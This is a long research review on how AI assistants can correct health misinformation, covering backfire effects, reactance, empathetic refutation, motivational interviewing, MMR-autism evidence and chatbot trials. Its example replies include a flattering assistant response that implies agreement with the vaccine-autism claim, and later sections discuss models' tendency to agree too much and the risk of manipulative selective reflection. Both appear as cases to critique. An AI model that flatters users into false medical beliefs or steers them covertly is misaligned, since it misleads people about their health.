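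Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) then tested the explanation directly in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments, 388 and 532 people rated 21 false claims and rated them again three weeks later. Only some of them read corrections. No claim backfired more among people who read the correction than among those who didn't. Apparent backfires were most common for the claims that people rated least consistently even without a correction (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73), and were unrelated to how important people thought the claim was.

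Distrustful users may be an exception. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, participants who had reason to be sceptical of a correction relied on the false claim more in their written answers than people who had seen no correction. One wrote that "they say" a sports arena hadn't caused a government deficit, "so it is probably due to the sports arena." The same people's ratings showed no backfire, so the result is shaky. Still, someone might reason this way about the CDC, which is another reason to cite sources the user accepts. Joe Riley's view of his cancer hardened after his son confronted him, though we can't tell from a single case what he would have believed otherwise.

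### How much a correction achieves

Corrections seem to have a small to moderate effect on average. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Nathan Walter and colleagues combined 24 studies of corrections to health misinformation on social media and found an average effect of d = 0.40. This means the average person who sees a correction believes the false claim less strongly than about 66% of people who don't see one. If corrections had no effect, that number would be 50%. The researchers couldn't rule out that their average was too high because studies in which corrections failed went unpublished.

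A larger meta-analysis is less encouraging. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 205 results on correcting scientific misinformation and found an average effect of d = 0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.43), which isn't clearly different from zero. Corrections were less effective on health than on other subjects, and less effective on politically polarised issues. Childhood vaccination in the United States is now both a health subject and a polarised issue. Detailed corrections worked better. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* also concludes that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and work best when they give a detailed reason.

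These studies mostly tested a single fixed message, which can't address the reader's replies. A conversation might work better, and dialogues with an AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

Corrections vary in how long their effects last. In Swire-Thompson's experiments, people who had read corrections still held more accurate beliefs three weeks later. Nyhan concludes that effects can last for weeks but often fade, especially when politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim. After President Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. A parent who returns to the same relatives and social media feed after the chat may also start to believe the false claim again, so an assistant should expect to explain the autism evidence more than once.

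An AI assistant has one advantage over a fact-checking website, because it can correct a false claim when a user asks about it. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check, according to Nyhan.

### Wordings that make people angry

The psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed the idea of reactance in 1966, argued that it can make people want a forbidden option more. Reactance doesn't require a false belief, so a parent can know that the MMR vaccine is safe and still bristle at an order to get it.

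In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen worked out how to measure reactance, people's resistance to feeling pressured. They gave about 400 students messages in favour of flossing or against heavy drinking, some worded forcefully and others more mildly. Forceful wording made students feel that someone was trying to limit their choices. Those who felt this way became angrier and thought of more objections. The two responses were so closely tied that Dillard and Shen treated them as a single reaction, which made the messages less persuasive.

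Commands such as "you must" and "you have to" are the clearest example of wording that provokes backlash. "I'd recommend the vaccine" gives the same advice without an order. Claude Miller and colleagues found in 2007 that a short closing note telling readers the choice was theirs also made them feel less threatened. A plain command is still right in an emergency.

Labels and moralising probably provoke the same reaction, though there seems to be no direct evidence from people whom an assistant has just called "anti-vax".

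Calling a parent an "anti-vaxxer" labels them as a kind of person, and telling them to "think of the babies you could infect" implies that they haven't, but neither adds any evidence about the vaccine.

The American Psychological Association's review doesn't necessarily contradict this, though it reports that corrections worked equally well whether their tone was rude, affirming or neutral. Studies of corrections on social media typically show people an exchange between strangers and measure what the onlookers believe. An onlooker can learn from a rude correction even if the person being corrected stops reading.

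Survey experiments are also bad at detecting people who leave, because participants usually get paid to finish. There is one hint in the flu experiment, where 178 of the 1,000 participants didn't take part in the second wave. People very worried about side effects were especially likely to drop out, but there is no evidence that the correction drove them away.

### Two ways to build a correction

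The *Debunking Handbook* (current edition 2020), a free guide by Stephan Lewandowsky, John Cook and colleagues, recommends a fixed order: fact, warning, fallacy, fact. The empathetic refutational interview, which Holford and colleagues developed for doctors, starts with the patient instead of the fact.

| Step | *Debunking Handbook* | Empathetic refutational interview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fact: "Children who get the MMR are no more likely to be autistic than children who don't." | Elicit: "What made you decide against this particular shot?" |
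| 2 | Warning: "A common myth says that the vaccine causes autism." | Affirm: "Anyone who saw that happen would wonder about the shot." |
| 3 | Fallacy: "Signs of autism often appear at the age when children get the MMR, so one can follow the other by chance." | Refute: the same explanation, tied to what the family saw |
| 4 | Fact: the opening fact again | Inform: what the vaccine does, its risks and the risks of measles |

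The handbook's order suits an article or a leaflet, whose author can't ask readers questions. It also suits a user who asks "Does the MMR cause autism?", because the answer should begin with "No". The interview suits the parent with the nephew, who has described an experience and would find a bare fact cold. Both approaches explain why the claim is wrong, which seems to matter. *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women* cites a meta-analysis in which messages did better when they refuted a scientific misconception.

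Holford's team tested the interview's affirmation and refutation in four randomised online experiments, in which people judged a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient. Vaccine-hesitant participants trusted the empathetic doctor more than one who refuted the claim without empathy, and were more open to talking further. Their underlying attitudes to vaccination changed little.

Real consultations gave somewhat better results. Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025), in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, trained ten Romanian family doctors in the empathetic method and compared them with ten untrained doctors and ten trained in motivational interviewing. The doctors talked to 334 patients who were hesitant about flu or HPV vaccines. Patients of the doctors trained in the empathetic method were more willing to get vaccinated afterwards than patients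 of untrained doctors, after adjustment for their initial willingness. The share who booked appointments was also 28 percentage points higher, but with so few doctors this could be chance. These patients were no less satisfied with the conversation, although their doctors had contradicted them.

The groups differed a good deal at the start, and one doctor admitted choosing patients who seemed able to follow the discussion. Also, people who make an appointment don't necessarily get vaccinated.

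The man who wants herbs instead of chemotherapy is closer to the people in a trial from Peru. *Effects of debunking interventions on endorsement of alternative medicine* (Fasce, Rosales-Trabuco and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 167 people who believed to some degree in the egg cleanse, a ritual in which a healer rubs a raw egg over the body to draw out illness. One group read a general refutation from a fictitious doctor, another read affirmations and refutations matched to the two reasons each person had chosen, and a third read nothing.

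Both refutations weakened people's reasons for using the egg cleanse, and the general one did at least as well as the matched one (d = 0.50 vs. 0.40). In the main analysis, neither changed how effective people thought the ritual was or whether they planned to use it. The matched version made people trust the doctor much more, but it didn't make them significantly more open to continuing the conversation. Only the matched version included affirmations, so the trial can't separate the effect of empathy on trust from the effect of matching.

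Empathy therefore seems to help the assistant be heard and may help it keep the user's trust, but it hasn't been shown to make the correction more convincing.

### How directly to say that a claim is false

Softening a correction can make it too vague to work. In an experiment in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, about 200 people saw either no correction or one of four kinds. Each correction either named the false information or referred to it vaguely, and did so with or without another explanation for what had happened. People who got a vague correction with no other explanation relied on the false information as much as people who got no correction. The other three kinds of correction reduced that reliance.

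For the parent, this means naming the claim and offering another way to understand what happened to the nephew. A parent who has already asked the assistant to say they are right could read agreement into a sentence like "Research on autism is reassuring overall, but every family has to weigh these concerns for itself," even though every word of it is defensible.

Training in empathy can make corrections easier to mistake for agreement. One Romanian doctor in the group trained in motivational interviewing resolved never to contradict patients again, saying, "I always say: 'Yes, it's true'." The doctor then offers another side, but a patient may remember only the agreement. In Peru, one affirmation was that many people use alternative medicine without negative consequences, and it came just before an explanation that the egg cleanse has no proven effect. An assistant should affirm the feeling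 or the experience, and reject the claim in a sentence that nobody could mistake for agreement.

The assistant doesn't need to explain who started the myth. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) found no evidence that corrections worked better when they explained that the false information came from deception or an honest mistake. The parent is worried about a nephew, so the assistant can leave out the history of the doctor who launched the autism scare unless they ask.

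### Repeating the myth and answering several at once

Communicators were once told not to repeat a myth, in case people remembered it and forgot that it was false. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces much of the evidence for this to one unpublished study, in which people read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Sainani found a draft of the study in a web archive. People who had read the flyer rated their likelihood of getting vaccinated at 3.2 out of 9, compared with 3.1 for those who hadn't. The draft may not be the final version, but it doesn't support the warning.

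A 2017 experiment that presented myths and facts about the MMR vaccine reported a backfire effect after a week. A later attempt to repeat the experiment with better measures, described in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, found no such effect. An assistant can therefore name the myth once so that the user knows what it is correcting. It has less reason to bring up myths the user hasn't mentioned.

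Users often make several false claims in one message. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in 2019 that adding counterarguments didn't make a refutation less effective, so a long answer isn't known to backfire, but it may still obscure the point that matters. The assistant should probably correct the claim behind the user's decision, along with any that could hurt someone soon, and offer to go through the rest. If a user says that vaccines contain mercury, that measles is harmless and that vitamin A can replace the shot, the assistant should correct the vitamin A claim first, because large doses can poison a child.

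### The evidence on the MMR and autism

The fear that vaccines cause autism began with a 1998 paper about 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. Researchers have since compared large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children. In Denmark, Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 children, of whom 6,517, or about 1 in 100, received an autism diagnosis. The rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. If 100 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children had a diagnosis, that interval would correspond to 85 to 102 in every 10,000 vaccinated children.

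Kreesten Madsen and colleagues had found almost the same ratio, 0.92, among 537,303 Danish children in 2002. A parent with autism in the family may wonder whether their child is an exception. In 2015 Anjali Jain and colleagues studied 95,727 American children with older siblings and found no added risk of autism from the MMR, even when the older sibling was autistic.

These studies are observational, and parents who notice early signs of autism may delay the vaccine, which would make it look safer than it is. Hviid's team checked several groups of children at higher risk and found no increase in autism in any of them. No study can exclude an effect on a handful of children, but a common effect would have shown up.

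Coincidence is a more plausible explanation for the nephew's story than it may seem. Suppose 30 in every 10,000 children lose words at some point between their first and second birthdays (an invented figure), and a country gives the MMR to 3 million one-year-olds a year. About 9,000 of them would lose words that year. If the vaccine played no part, roughly 350 would still do so within two weeks of the shot (9,000 × 2/52), and their families would see what this parent's family saw.

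### Measles and vaccine risks per 10,000

Risks are easier to compare as counts out of the same number than as percentages or phrases like "very rare". The measles figures below come mainly from a 2004 review of American cases by Robert Perry and Neal Halsey. Doctors are less likely to report mild cases, so the true risks may be somewhat lower.

| Out of 10,000 | Event | Number affected |
|---|---|---|
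| People who catch measles | Hospital stay | About 1,900 |
| | Pneumonia | About 600 |
| | Brain inflammation | About 10 |
| | Death | 10 to 30 |
| Children who get a dose of the MMR | Seizure from fever | About 3 |
| | Low platelet count, usually temporary | About 0.3 |
| | Severe allergic reaction | Less than 0.1 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because every vaccinated child faces the vaccine's risks but only some unvaccinated children catch measles. The assistant should be ready for this objection, since a sceptical parent may raise it. Suppose 1 in 100 unvaccinated children catches measles (an invented figure). Among 10,000 unvaccinated children, there would be 100 cases, with about 19 hospital stays and 6 cases of pneumonia. If all 10,000 had one dose, which is about 93% effective, there would be about 7 cases and 1 hospital stay, plus 3 seizures from fever after vaccination. The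 vaccinated group still fares much better, and the difference grows in an outbreak.

### Three replies about the nephew

The parent has written, "My nephew stopped talking right after his." A flattering assistant might reply:

> I'm so sorry. You know your family better than any official, and after seeing that, it makes complete sense that you want to protect your child. A lot of parents are asking the same questions about this vaccine.

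This never says that the MMR causes autism, but the parent will reasonably conclude that the assistant agrees with them. An alienating assistant might reply:

> That's a debunked anti-vax myth. The study behind it was retracted years ago, and dozens of others have found no link. You have to vaccinate your child. Refusing is selfish, because it puts babies and cancer patients at risk.

The facts here are right, yet the reply contains a label, a command and an accusation, and ignores the nephew. A better reply would be:

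> I'm sorry about your nephew. That must have been frightening, and anyone would wonder about a shot he'd just had. I can't tell you why he stopped talking, but the MMR doesn't cause autism. Signs of autism often appear around the age when children get this vaccine, so some children will lose words soon after it by coincidence. Researchers in Denmark followed more than 650,000 children, and those who had the MMR were no more likely to be autistic than those who hadn't. About 3 in 10,000 children have a seizure from fever after the shot, which rarely does lasting harm. Of 10,000 people who catch measles, about 1,900 end up in hospital and 10 to 30 die. I'd recommend the vaccine, though the decision is yours. Is anything else about it worrying you?

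The closing question is there because the parents in the 2014 experiment stopped believing that vaccines cause autism but became less willing to vaccinate.

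## Motivational interviewing step by step, and its record with vaccines

People can accept a correction and still refuse the treatment. In motivational interviewing (MI), the counselor starts from the refusal instead of the false belief, and tries to draw out the person's own reasons for changing. Reviews have found that MI helps some people drink less, stop smoking or take their medicines. The evidence that it gets more people vaccinated is weak.

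### Why arguing can entrench a refusal

The American psychologist William Miller first described MI in 1983, after years of work with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick, a psychologist based in Wales. Alcohol counsellors in the United States often confronted drinkers about their "denial", and Miller suspected that the confrontation was causing much of it.

The theory is that most people with a habit they might change are ambivalent. A drinker may love the bar and worry about his liver. If the counsellor argues for cutting down, the drinker tends to defend his drinking, and hearing himself do so makes him more committed to it. If he brings up his liver himself, the same process should work in favour of change. MI counsellors call a person's arguments for changing "change talk" and the arguments for staying put "sustain talk".

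The evidence for this theory is stronger on sustain talk (what clients say against changing) than on change talk (what they say in favour of it). In 1993 Miller and two colleagues randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a confrontational counselling style or a listening one. The drinkers in the confrontational group argued back more. The two groups drank about the same amount a year later, but the more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more that client was drinking. Counsellors may also have confronted the clients who were doing worst. In 2014 Molly Magill and colleagues combined studies that had coded what clients said in their sessions. Sustain talk predicted worse outcomes, but change talk on its own didn't clearly predict better ones. An assistant therefore has more reason to avoid provoking users into defending a refusal than to expect that users who voice a reason to vaccinate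 will get vaccinated.

### Four processes and four skills

Miller and Rollnick divide a conversation into four processes, and counsellors return to an earlier one when needed. The examples use the case of the man with a treatable cancer who wants herbs instead of chemotherapy.

| Process | What the counsellor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | Builds enough trust to talk | "How have things been since you got the diagnosis?" |
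| Focusing | Agrees on a subject | "We could talk about the herbs, or about what worries you in the chemotherapy. Which would help more?" |
| Evoking | Draws out the person's own reasons for change | "You haven't cancelled Thursday's appointment with the oncologist. What made you keep it?" |
| Planning | Helps the person settle on a next step | "What do you want to ask her on Thursday?" |

Planning comes last because someone who hasn't yet found a reason to change will probably answer a question about next steps with reasons not to take any.

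Counsellors use the same four skills throughout. Here they are with the man whose statin gave him severe muscle pain:

- An open question: "What happened when you told your doctor about the pain?"
- An affirmation, which recognises something good in what the person has done or cares about: "You went back and told him, even though he'd brushed you off before."
- A reflection, which restates what the person said and may add a careful guess: "You'd take something for your cholesterol, but not if it hurts like that again."
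- A summary: "So the pain was bad, your doctor didn't take it seriously, and your father's heart attack still worries you. Have I missed anything?"

The reflection and the summary each include a reason for treatment and a reason against it. The man gave both reasons himself, and hearing them together may help him weigh them.

### Asking before telling

MI counsellors also give facts, in a sequence that trainers call ask-offer-ask. With the woman who thinks statins are all about money, it might go like this:

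1. Ask what she knows: "What have you read about who profits from statins?"
2. Ask permission: "Would it help if I told you what they cost now?"
3. Inform: "Most are generics that cost a few dollars a month, so nobody makes much from your prescription."
4. Ask what she makes of it: "How does that fit with what you'd read?"

Motivational interviewing includes asking permission before giving advice because unsolicited advice can harden resistance, according to *Addressing vaccine hesitancy* (Labbé, Bacon and colleagues, 2025). An assistant needs to ask less often than a doctor does because most users start with a question, which already gives permission.

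Fasce and colleagues point out that MI has no step for telling people they are wrong, and this showed in their field test with doctors in Romania. Doctors trained in the empathetic refutational method found anti-vaccine arguments much easier to answer afterwards, while those trained in MI found them about as hard as before. An assistant that has to be accurate should listen as MI teaches but also correct false medical claims.

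### Talks on maternity wards

The most encouraging vaccine results come from Quebec. *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, 2019) describes 20-minute MI sessions that research assistants held with parents a day or two after a birth. Among 1,223 parents, the share who said they would "certainly" vaccinate their baby at two months rose from 78% to 90%. The average score on a 100-point hesitancy scale fell from 27 to 16.

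These parents belonged to one arm of a randomised trial, but they had no comparison group because the parents in the other arm didn't fill in the second questionnaire. Some may have given the answers they thought their visitor wanted. Hardly any were firm refusers, since only eight of the 1,223 had said "certainly not" beforehand.

A French trial reported in *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* (Verger, Cogordan and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a comparison group matters. It randomly assigned 733 new mothers to an MI session with a midwife or a four-page leaflet. Hesitancy fell from 34.8 to 23.4 points in the MI group, much like the result in Quebec, but it also fell from 33.2 to 27.6 in the leaflet group. The session's own effect was therefore about 5.8 points, half of the total drop in the MI group. The session also raised intention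 to vaccinate by 0.6 on a ten-point scale.

The mothers who were most hesitant before the French sessions had the largest net drop in hesitancy, at 9.9 points. This is encouraging for counselling distrustful people, but most mothers answered both questionnaires on the same day, and these results don't measure actual vaccinations.

An earlier Quebec pilot did measure uptake. Gagneur's team reports that the session raised vaccination coverage at seven months by 7%, and that children whose parents had the session were 9% more likely to be fully vaccinated up to the age of two. But the pilot wasn't randomised. The comparison group in the long-term study consisted of mothers who had been screened out or hadn't consented, according to *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*. Parents who agree to a talk about vaccines may already be more willing to vaccinate.

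The pilot's researchers checked for this and found no significant difference in coverage between children whose mothers refused the session and other children whose mothers didn't have one. *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* still urges caution, because more of the comparison mothers had older children or a baby in intensive care. Quebec began extending the sessions to all its maternity wards in 2017.

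### Trials that trained clinicians

The best-known success is a 2018 trial of HPV vaccination that Amanda Dempsey and colleagues ran in 16 Colorado practices. *The potential population‐based impact of an HPV vaccination intervention in Colorado* reports that the share of adolescents who started the vaccine series rose by 9.5 percentage points more in the eight practices with the programme than in the others, and the share who completed it rose by 4.4 points more.

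The improvement can't be credited to MI alone, because the programme also included fact sheets, a website, pictures of diseases, a decision aid, and training in how to open the conversation. In interviews for *Provider and Parent Perspectives on Enhanced Communication Tools*, medical staff said that MI had helped them most with hesitant parents, and that a more assertive opening had worked best for introducing the vaccine.

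Trials with the parents of younger children have been disappointing. In a trial published in 2015, Nora Henrikson and colleagues trained doctors to talk to vaccine-hesitant parents. Kaushik, Fomicheva and colleagues (2025) cite it as support for MI in *Pediatric Vaccine Hesitancy in the United States*. But Douglas Opel, one of Henrikson's co-authors, describes its results as negative and says its method differed from the one he tested later.

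That later trial, *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake* (Opel, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), involved 24 clinics in Washington and Colorado. Clinicians in half of them learned to announce that vaccines were due and to switch to MI if a parent objected. Unlike most researchers, Opel's team looked only at the 937 families whose parent started out with a negative view of vaccines, so this trial is the closest of these to the case of the parent refusing the MMR.

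The training made no clear difference. By 19 months, 22.2% of children in the trained clinics had received every vaccine on time, compared with 18.2% in the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 3.04. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. Children in Washington did better with the training, but the researchers hadn't planned to analyse the states separately. Outcomes within each clinic were so alike that the trial would have needed about 62 clinics to detect the effect the researchers were looking for. The pandemic stopped the team from filming visits, so nobody knows how well the clinicians used MI.

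A much larger trial at ten US veterans' health facilities also found no clear benefit. *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention* (Seal, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) followed 338,718 patients for a year after half of the facilities had offered MI training to their staff. The odds of getting a Covid vaccine were 1.16 times as high at the facilities that offered training (0.89 to 1.50). Training sessions lasted from 10 minutes to two hours, and few people came to the monthly follow-ups. By then nearly 80% of the patients had already had their first course of the vaccine, so those left were mostly people who had been turning it down for over a year.

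Results were more positive in the small Romanian field test, where patients of the ten doctors trained in MI were 34 percentage points more likely than patients of untrained doctors to say they had booked a vaccination. This difference was statistically significant, unlike the gain with the refutational method.

### The pooled evidence

Labbé's team expected MI to work better than education, meaning leaflets, videos, talks and other ways of supplying information. They collected 118 studies published up to November 2022, but only ten were about MI, and only four of those were randomised trials that could be included in the comparison with usual care.

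| | MI | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials compared with usual care | 4 | 55 |
| Risk ratio for getting vaccinated (95% confidence interval) | 1.07 (0.78 to 1.45) | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.16) |
| If 50 in 100 people vaccinate with usual care, the number who would do so | 54 (39 to 73) | 55 (52 to 58) |
| Share vaccinated in the comparison groups | 56% | 39% |

Education therefore has a small benefit that is unlikely to be due to chance. The best estimate for MI is almost the same, but with only four trials, the true effect could be a large benefit, nothing, or even some harm. Labbé and colleagues didn't find that education works better than MI, since the difference was far from statistically significant.

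MI may not have had a fair test. More people in its comparison groups got vaccinated without it, which left less room for improvement. Only one of the ten studies formally assessed the counsellors' skill at MI, and seven described the training partly or not at all. Better-designed MI studies also reported higher uptake, as one would expect if poor delivery were the problem, though with so few studies this could easily be chance. This defence would be more convincing if newer trials had done better, but neither Opel's nor Seal's, which both measured vaccinations and came after the review's search, found a clear effect.

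MI is therefore a reasonable way for an assistant to conduct the conversation, but developers should not expect it to raise vaccination rates. MI's supporters also tend to undervalue plain information.

### "He's due for his shots today"

A clinician's opening line may matter more than anything that follows. Opel, Mangione-Smith and colleagues (2015) filmed 111 vaccine discussions between parents and 16 clinicians for *The Influence of Provider Communication Behaviors on Parental Vaccine Acceptance*. Some clinicians used a presumptive opening, which assumes the child will be vaccinated ("Well we have to do some shots"), while others used a participatory one ("What do you want to do about shots?").

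Parents were far less likely to accept every vaccine after a participatory opening, which asked what they wanted, than after a presumptive one (odds ratio 0.04). If 90 in 100 parents accepted after a presumptive opening (an invented figure), about 26 in 100 would accept after a participatory one. But parents had 17 times the odds of rating the visit highly after a participatory opening. This estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 200.

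Clinicians might save the open question for parents they expect to refuse, which would exaggerate the difference in acceptance. Opel's team adjusted for parents' hesitancy, but a questionnaire won't capture everything a family doctor knows about them. *Nudging toward vaccination* summarises a randomised trial in 30 clinics that supports the presumptive approach. Training clinicians to announce the HPV vaccine raised uptake, but training them to hold open-ended conversations about it didn't.

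Under the presumptive approach, parents can still refuse a vaccine but may not notice that they are being nudged to accept it. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* describes a reply to Opel by Julie Leask and colleagues, who argued that the approach encourages acquiescence and could reduce vaccination in the long run by damaging trust.

The presumptive opening doesn't suit an assistant, whatever its merits in a clinic. When a doctor says the shots are due, a parent can go along without effort because the child can get them during the visit. A parent who goes along with a chatbot still has to book and keep an appointment, which leaves plenty of time to reconsider. The parent in the running example also began by refusing, so an assistant that talked as if the matter were settled would be ignoring the message. An annoyed user can also close the app,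 whereas a parent who dislikes a pediatrician's manner will often return for the next check-up anyway.

Two practices from the clinic are still worth copying. An assistant can say when a vaccine is due, and it can keep recommending the vaccine after a first objection. In the filmed visits, 14 parents objected at first but accepted every vaccine by the end, and in 13 of those cases the clinician had stuck to the recommendation. None of the 14 had refused outright, though, so persistence may work less well with parents who have.

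### What an assistant can't take from the clinic

MI assumes the person is ambivalent. Seal's team notes that MI works less well with people who have little ambivalence about changing, and offers this as one reason for its own result. A user who writes "I'm not giving my one-year-old the MMR" may have none, but "Tell me I'm right" could be a request for reassurance from someone who isn't sure. The assistant can find out by asking what, if anything, would make the vaccine worth considering. If the answer is "nothing", more questions to draw out change talk will feel like pestering.

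MI also takes practice. The three French midwives had five and a half hours of online lessons, a two-and-a-half-day workshop and a month of practice that included discussing a recording with a specialist. An assistant doesn't get tired or run out of time, which were serious obstacles for the clinicians. Developers have built chatbots in the MI style, including one that Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in Hong Kong. But a model can produce sentences that sound like MI without identifying which of the user's words matter, just as a clinician can after ten minutes of training.

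A long relationship may matter less than people assume, since the Quebec research assistants and the French midwives were usually strangers who met each mother once. But they sat at her bedside in a hospital where she had chosen to give birth. Someone who distrusts hospitals and is typing to a company's software starts with less trust, and nobody has shown that a few good reflections can make up for that.

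### Is it manipulation?

Suppose the man with cancer writes, "Chemo is poison, and it's a business. My brother did all right on it, I suppose." MI training teaches counsellors to listen for change talk and encourage it, so many would respond to the second sentence by saying, "Your brother came through it." The man then talks about his brother, and they don't discuss his claim that chemotherapy is a business.

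This selective reflection is the most disputed part of MI. The counsellor says nothing false, but chooses which of the man's thoughts to have him dwell on, and the man probably doesn't notice. The philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treat managing information to control someone's decision as a form of manipulation, and selective reflection comes close to that. Some of the Romanian doctors were untroubled by this. They compared their new techniques to sales methods and spoke of using them to "manipulate" patients in the right direction.

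Miller and Rollnick have three answers. First, they say MI can't create a motive that isn't already there, so the brother counts only because the man cares about him. Second, they say counsellors must act for the client's benefit. They added compassion to the principles of MI in 2013, partly because a salesperson could use the same skills. Third, they advise counsellors to stay neutral and explore both sides equally when no option is clearly better for the person, as with donating a kidney or having a child.

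The first answer is weak, since dwelling on one motive and ignoring another can change a decision as surely as adding a new motive. The second won't reassure people who distrust medicine, because they doubt claims to be acting for their benefit. The third is the most useful for an assistant. The assistant can recommend the MMR or treatment for a curable cancer, where the evidence strongly favors one choice, but it should stay neutral if the woman with pelvic pain is choosing between two reasonable operations.

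An assistant can also avoid most of the problem by reflecting both sides of what a person says. To the man it could write, "You think of chemotherapy as a business, and you've also seen it work for your brother." If it also states its recommendation openly, he can take that into account when he weighs its questions. This makes the assistant somewhat less able to steer him, but the trials give little reason to think that steering does much good.

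### When affirmation becomes endorsement

MI asks counsellors to affirm people often, and models already tend to agree too much, so an assistant told to use MI could easily end up flattering. It can happen in small steps. With the parent, an assistant might write:

1. "You care a lot about keeping him safe."
2. "You've clearly thought hard about this."
3. "You're right to be careful about what goes into his body."

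The first line is true of nearly every parent. The second praises the parent's reasoning, which the assistant can't judge if it has seen only a complaint about the CDC. Kaushik and colleagues recommend a very similar line to pediatricians. It may be harmless coming from a doctor who is about to recommend the vaccine, but a parent who gets it from a chatbot could take it as approval of the refusal. By the third line, the assistant has accepted that the vaccine is something to be careful about.

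Reflections carry a similar risk in writing. A counsellor who says "So the CDC can't be trusted" can show by tone of voice that these are the client's words. On a screen, the sentence looks like the assistant's own opinion, and the parent could send a screenshot of it to a relative as proof. Adding "you feel that" or "from what you've seen" solves this, though it sounds a little stiff.

Statements about choice can also be false. "It's your decision" is true, but "whatever you decide will be right for your family" is a medical claim, and it is false if the family decides to skip the MMR vaccine.

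### The parent's next exchange

The assistant's reply about the nephew ended by asking whether anything else about the vaccine was worrying the parent. Suppose the answer is, "Okay, maybe it was a coincidence. But if he gets the shot and something happens, I did that to him." This is a common fear. Labbé's team cites a Canadian survey in which parents named the fear of causing side effects as one of the main reasons for their hesitancy. More figures about autism wouldn't address it. In MI form, the assistant's reply could have three parts:

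| Move | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Reflection of both sides | "You can see that it may have been a coincidence, and you'd still blame yourself if anything happened after a shot you'd agreed to." |
| Affirmation | "You take being responsible for him seriously." |
| Evoking question | "If you did decide to get it, what would be your main reason?" |

The parent might reply that measles is spreading in the next county, and that the daycare would send an unvaccinated child home for three weeks after a case. "I can't miss three weeks of work." An assistant would probably not have opened with the parent's job, and might have seemed callous if it had. But it is the parent's own reason, and the next reply can build on it:

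| Move | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Reflection of change talk | "So an outbreak could keep him home for weeks, and you can't afford that." |
| Permission | "Here's what to expect after the shot, since you're worried about causing harm. Skip it if you'd rather not read it now." |
| Information | "If he gets a fever, it will most likely start 7 to 12 days later. The rare seizures I mentioned usually stop within a few minutes, but a doctor should see him after any seizure, and you should call an ambulance if one lasts more than five." |
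| Recommendation and choice | "I'd still recommend the shot. It's your decision." |
| Checking and planning | "How does that sit with you? If you're leaning towards it, would it help to ask the clinic who you could call if he gets a fever that week?" |

An in-person counsellor would wait for the parent to agree before giving the information. The assistant gives it straight away and lets the parent skip it, because each extra exchange gives the parent another chance to leave.

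The parent may only say, "I'll think about it." The CDC's *Talking with Parents about Vaccines* tells clinicians that success with very hesitant parents may mean that they agree to talk again, and suggests settling on one action, such as another appointment or something to read. The assistant can't book the appointment, but it can offer to write two or three questions for the parent to take to the clinic.

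## What trials of vaccine chatbots found

Talking to a chatbot for a few minutes makes people say they are more likely to vaccinate, but a good leaflet does this about as well. In the one trial where a chatbot increased vaccinations and bookings, most parents were already willing to vaccinate. None of the trials specifically recruited people who distrusted doctors or health agencies, so the results apply only loosely to a parent who refuses the MMR vaccine.

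Three of the five trials are about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancers. Neil Sehgal and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published one in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2026. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* describes a larger American trial, and *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one from China. The other two trials combined a chatbot with motivational interviewing (MI). Li and colleagues tested theirs in Hong Kong with adults hesitant about Covid vaccines, and *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* describes a trial with American parents hesitant about the MMR vaccine.

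| Trial | Participants | Chatbot and exposure | Comparison | Result at the end | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose child was unvaccinated or of unknown status | GPT-4o, at least 3 minutes | No message; official leaflets, at least 3 minutes | Intention compared with no message: d = 0.48 and 0.33 for two chatbots, 0.53 for leaflets | At 45 days only the leaflets were ahead (d = 0.17); no effect on uptake |
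| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* | 7,368 Americans with unvaccinated children or no children yet | GPT-4 Turbo, one conversation | CDC brochure; chat about something else | Intention up 8 to 10 points out of 100 with the chatbot, 6 to 8 with the brochure | Before-and-after measures only |
| Hou and colleagues | 2,671 parents of girls in middle school | GPT-4 with official Chinese information, two weeks' access | Usual care | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, compared with 1.8% | Outcome measured after two weeks only |
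| Li and colleagues | 177 hesitant adults | MI chatbot in a five-week online course | Weekly links to government websites | No significant effect on hesitancy; d = 0.52 for readiness, 0.54 for trust in government | No significant differences at 3 or 6 months |
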